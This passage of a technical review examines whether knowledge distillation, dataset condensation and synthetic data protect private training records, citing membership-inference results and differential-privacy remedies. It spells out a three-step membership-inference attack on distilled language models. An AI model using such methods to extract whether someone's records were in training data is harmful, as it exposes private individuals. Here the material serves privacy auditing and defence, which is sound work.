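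### How an unfamiliar image carries a memory

The student in data-free distillation never received a private image. In each of 240 rounds, the generator made 256 new images, the teacher labeled them, and the student trained on all the images generated so far. The generator was trained only to produce images that caused the same average activity inside the teacher as the private images did.

Zhao and Zhang looked for generated images that resembled the mislabeled private ones. They found a pair, one generated and one private, that scored only 0.1661 on a standard measure of structural similarity, where identical images score 1. Yet the teacher's outputs for the two images had a correlation of nearly 0.999. Their explanation is that the generated image activated the teacher's memory of the private one, so the student learned part of that memory when it copied the teacher's answer.

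A high correlation in one selected pair can't show that the teacher was reacting to that particular frog, because the teacher has only ten outputs, one for each class, and any two images it confidently classifies as trucks will have similar outputs. The attack results are better evidence that memorized information passed through distillation, because the two groups of models differ only in whether the frog was in the private set.

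An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues supports the same mechanism with real images. An attacker tried to tell whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in a teacher's private set, using only the teacher's predictions for ten other images, and was right 73% of the time. Only two of the ten images showed birds. The others had similar red colors, and the teacher's predictions for them leaned slightly more toward "bird" if it had trained on the parrot. Such traces are faint for most images. Across the whole private set, the attack found only about 1 member in 1,000 at a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Without a step that selected the most informative images, it did no better than guessing.

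The memorization that reaches the student is also usually too weak to show in its answers. The teacher gave the wrong label to every mislabeled image in its private set, but the student did so for only 5.28% of them. A developer who checked only the student's answers would conclude that it had memorized almost none of these images. LiRA still identified 43% of them, because it measures the probability the student assigns to the wrong label, even when another label ranks first.

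### Images that give away more than the model does

Dataset condensation produces a small set of synthetic images, here 10,000, that have much the same effect on a model during training as the full private set. The process can start from random noise, outside images or some of the private images, and then gradually alters this starting material.

With one condensation method, starting the process from private images raised the share of members the attack found from 0.18% to 18.02%. Nearly all of the increase came from the images used as starting points. The attack found 89% of the mislabeled images used this way and 0.16% of the rest, which is close to the rate from guessing. The National Academies panel reported the same pattern for synthetic health records.

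With another method, the same attack found only 1.51% of members, although the synthetic images still looked almost exactly like the private images they had started from. The student had learned the wrong label for the altered frog but still classified the original as a frog, so LiRA had little to detect. A failed attack on the student therefore does not show that the records used to train it are safe to publish, since anyone who saw these synthetic images would have recognized the private ones.

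### Diffusion images and the limits of wrong labels

In the diffusion experiment, Zhao and Zhang took Stable Diffusion, an image generator already trained on a huge public collection, and fine-tuned it on the private set. They then gave it each private image and a text prompt, and it produced an altered version. The student trained on the altered images with the original labels, without a teacher.

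This method leaks because an altered image of a frog mislabeled "truck" still shows a frog and still has the wrong label. The student therefore learns nearly the same mistake as a model trained on the private image. The attack found 12.65% of the members, although Zhao and Zhang had only 16 comparison models for this method because each one took so much computation.

Zhao and Zhang also generated images from the text prompt alone, and the attack then performed close to chance. The fine-tuned generator may have memorized little about individual images, or the test may be unable to detect what it did memorize. When prompted for a truck, the generator normally draws a truck, so the label "truck" is correct. The mislabeled frog could reach the student only if the generator drew a frog in response to that prompt. Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that this method is less sensitive to mislabeled images,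 but they still conclude that the fine-tuning causes no significant leakage, which their test can't establish.

Aerni and colleagues had already shown that the wrong test images can give misleading results. They attacked models that learn from images without using the labels, and found that mislabeling an image did not make it easier to detect. They then kept the same defense but replaced the 500 test images with unusual ones from ImageNet, a larger collection with many more kinds of objects. With direct access to the part of the model that had learned from the images, they could detect up to 65% of these, more than twice as many as before. The first test had missed this leakage because it relied on wrong labels, which these models don't use.

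A fair test of the text prompts would use unusual images with correct labels. The equivalent in survey data would be respondents with rare combinations of values, like Jon the surgeon in the earlier health survey, since an unusual person can affect the generator even if all their answers are accurate.

The 2019 defense trained both a teacher and a DC-GAN generator on the private set. In Zhao and Zhang's experiments, data-free distillation lacks the fitted generator, and the diffusion experiment lacks the teacher. If the DC-GAN produced an image close to the mislabeled frog, a teacher that had memorized the frog would probably label it a truck, so the combination could leak in much the same way as the altered images. The published attack accuracy can't rule this out because it is an average over ordinary images.

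### Earlier attacks on students

Aerni and colleagues tested data-free distillation before Zhao and Zhang did, and found even more leakage. Among the five defenses without a formal guarantee that they compared, data-free distillation looked like one of the most private on randomly chosen images. But on mislabeled images, the attack found 72.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and only one of the five defenses did worse. Their classifier and number of comparison models differed from Zhao and Zhang's, and we can't tell which difference explains the gap between their 72% and Zhao and Zhang's 43%. Aerni and colleagues also tried to build a stronger attack that exploited the generator but failed, so both figures come from an attack that makes no special use of the synthetic images.

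Another of the five was the 2021 self-distillation defense. Like knowledge cross-distillation, it labels each record using only teachers that never trained on that record. The attack found 13.8% of mislabeled images. The figure rose to 52.7% when each of these images had a correctly labeled twin that was in the private set half the time. The wrong label reached the student through the twin, and cross-distillation has the same weakness with duplicates. The figure stayed near 50% because the twin was often absent. When the twin was always present, the attack was almost perfect.

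A generator can create such twins by producing near-copies of private records. Jagielski and colleagues found the same effect when private images had near-duplicates among the reference images, and they recommend removing the duplicates. That advice is sensible for real reference records, but removing near-duplicates from generated records can itself create a leak, as it can in a synthetic file.

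Jagielski and colleagues used only real reference records, but two of their four datasets were tables, one of shopping records and one of hospital stays, so they are closer to an agency's data than CIFAR-10 is. They measured the attack's accuracy on each private record before and after distillation. For 5% of the records, distillation lowered that accuracy by less than 5 percentage points on the shopping data and less than 4 on the hospital data.

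Keeping the reference records secret did not prevent the attacks. The strongest attack trained comparison students on the same reference records as the target. A simpler attack trained only comparison teachers, on other data from the same population, and applied the results directly to the student. It also found many private records that were about as exposed after distillation as before.

Jagielski and colleagues' results also contradict Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's earlier finding that softening the teacher's probabilities weakened the attack. With LiRA, softer labels leaked more. Going from the softest labels to the sharpest cut the true positive rate at a 0.1% false positive rate to about a quarter, while the student's accuracy barely changed. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that the earlier benefit came from making the student less accurate.

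### The people behind a generated reference set

All these results concern people in the private set. The closest evidence for people in the reference set is a test by Jagielski and colleagues in which the sensitive images were the student's training images. The attacker didn't have the teacher, so he trained a substitute on similar data. He still identified up to 1% of the reference images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times as many as by guessing, and he did better when he knew which teacher the developer had used. Jagielski and colleagues warn developers not to expect distillation to give these records any protection.

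But those images were real, and the student trained on them directly. None of these studies measures what a student reveals about people whose records were used only to train the generator, which is the case that matters most for replacing private-adjacent data.

The experiment would be fairly simple to design. The researchers would train one teacher on a separate private set and leave it unchanged. They would pick 500 unusual people for the reference set, fit the generator 32 times with a random half of them included each time, and train one student on each set of generated records. Because the teacher never changes, any success in telling members from non-members must come through the generated records. For people in the private set, the same approach could separate leakage through the teacher from leakage through the records, by including a person when training the teacher but not when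 fitting the generator, or the reverse.

Until someone does this, the attacks on synthetic files are the best available guide, although an attack on the student model might succeed even where an attack on the records failed.

### Distilled language models

Results for language models are less clear. In *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025) ran up to three simple attacks on 12 teacher-student pairs, including versions of BERT, GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. They found no consistent difference in attack accuracy between teachers and students. Most differences were not significant, but in 7 of the 10 cases that were, the attack was less accurate against the teacher, so they suggest that distillation may weaken privacy.

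The evidence for this is poor. Cui and colleagues randomly chose the cutoff for classifying a text as a member, and many of the resulting accuracies are far below 50%. One attack on BERT was right only 10.3% of the time, but reversing its answers would make it right 89.7% of the time, so the low score isn't a sign of privacy. The same problem affects their evaluation of the defenses they propose. They count it as an improvement that one defense lowered an attack's accuracy against a small version of GPT-2 from 50.9% to 19.9%, but reversing the answers would give 80.1%.

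The members and non-members for BERT and GPT-2 also came from different kinds of text. BERT's members were passages from books, while its non-members came from a 2024 collection of instructions and answers. An attack could separate these by style without detecting membership.

*Leaky Students*, from September 2026, has a sounder design and found strong leakage. It concerns on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer to a question, the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word, and the student adjusts its own probabilities to match. The teacher, but not the student, also receives a reference answer, such as a doctor's confidential notes on the case. The attacker knows a question and its reference answer, and wants to know whether that pair was in the training data.

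The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker has the student write eight new answers, with the reference answer included in the prompt.
2. For each word, he compares the student's probability with the highest probability from eight comparison models that never trained on the pair.
3. He averages the differences, giving full weight to words that the student finds more likely than every comparison model does, and little weight to the rest.

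The third step matters because the traces are sparse. Only about 7% of words were more likely under one of the mathematics student models than under every comparison model. The experiment covered 15 student models in mathematics, medical questions and programming, each with 512 members and 512 non-members. The attack's average AUC was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the strongest existing attack on each student. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found between 21% and 74% of members.

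Most of the improvement came from examining newly written answers. The strongest existing attack reached an average AUC of 0.826 when it used the same answers. The usual approach measures the probability the student assigns to the reference answer, which reveals almost nothing here because the student was never trained to reproduce that answer. Hiding the probabilities weakened the attack, but with only the student's text it still identified 8% to 41% of members at the same false positive rate.

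These rates don't carry over to a generated reference set. In on-policy distillation, the student trains on the question from each private record while the teacher is given the answer. Distillation on generated reference records doesn't use the private records, so the teacher has only what it retained from its own training. The study does show that private information can reach a student through the teacher's probabilities alone, even when the student wrote all the text. It also shows that a tester who checks only the student's response to the private record can miss most of the leakage.

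Differential privacy stopped the attack. With noise added in training and a nominal ε of about 8, the attack's AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.51, about chance level. But the student's improvement from distillation also shrank, from 5.0 to 1.7 percentage points in mathematics and from 4.0 points to almost nothing on medical questions.

### Adding noise to the teacher's answers

Liu and colleagues' method is the most direct remedy for data-free distillation because it adds noise with a single ε meant to cover both routes. They report 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.

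If that guarantee holds, no attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find any private image more than 0.74% of the time, however unusual the image is. Zhao and Zhang's attack found 43% of mislabeled images when the teacher's answers had no noise. The loss of accuracy is larger on harder tasks. On chest X-rays, accuracy was 74.1% at ε = 1 and 81.7% at ε = 10, and on ImageNet no student got above 47.3% at ε = 1.

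The CIFAR-10 result would be remarkable, since it is more accurate than Zhao and Zhang's less accurate DP-SGD model, which had an ε of 44 million. Aerni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that existing techniques could not combine high accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8 or less. In the paper by Liu and colleagues, however, the formula for the method multiplies the noise by at most 0.005, while the formula for the privacy guarantee fits noise without that factor. If the program follows the first formula, the real ε could be far higher than the stated one. The code needs checking before anyone relies on it. Liu and colleagues tested the student against an attack that tries to reconstruct private images, but they report no membership attack that could reveal such a problem.

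Liu and colleagues also describe a variant in which the unprotected teacher, rather than the student, guides the generator. This raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 95.9% to 97.9%. They say the generator then loses its privacy guarantee but the student keeps it. This can't be right in general, because the student trains on images that depend on the private set, and the noise in the labels doesn't hide what the images contain.

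### Making the records private first

Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach and protect the records. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide written mostly by Google researchers, they call it a "common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is private by nature. They recommend that developers first make a differentially private synthetic version of the sensitive data and then use it almost as freely as public data, for instance to train models, look for errors or have people label it.

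The guide surveys many methods, so it gives no single ε or accuracy figure. For tables, it reports that the leading methods still choose a set of statistics, measure them with noise and fit a model to the results. The ONS made its synthetic census file this way, at ε = 1. Ponomareva and colleagues also see a security advantage in this approach, because once the developer has drawn the records, the generator can be kept private or deleted, and nobody can attack it. They still recommend testing the synthetic data for leakage before anyone uses it.

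In distillation, this protects against leakage through the synthetic records but not through the teacher's labels. The guide's permission to use the synthetic data freely doesn't cover labels from a teacher trained on other confidential records.

A developer who has only one sensitive dataset could avoid using a teacher by including the labels in the synthetic data. A model trained on those records would have the generator's ε and need no further protection. Distillation is worthwhile only if a teacher trained on the real records gives better labels than the generator does, and the teacher's labels need their own privacy bound.
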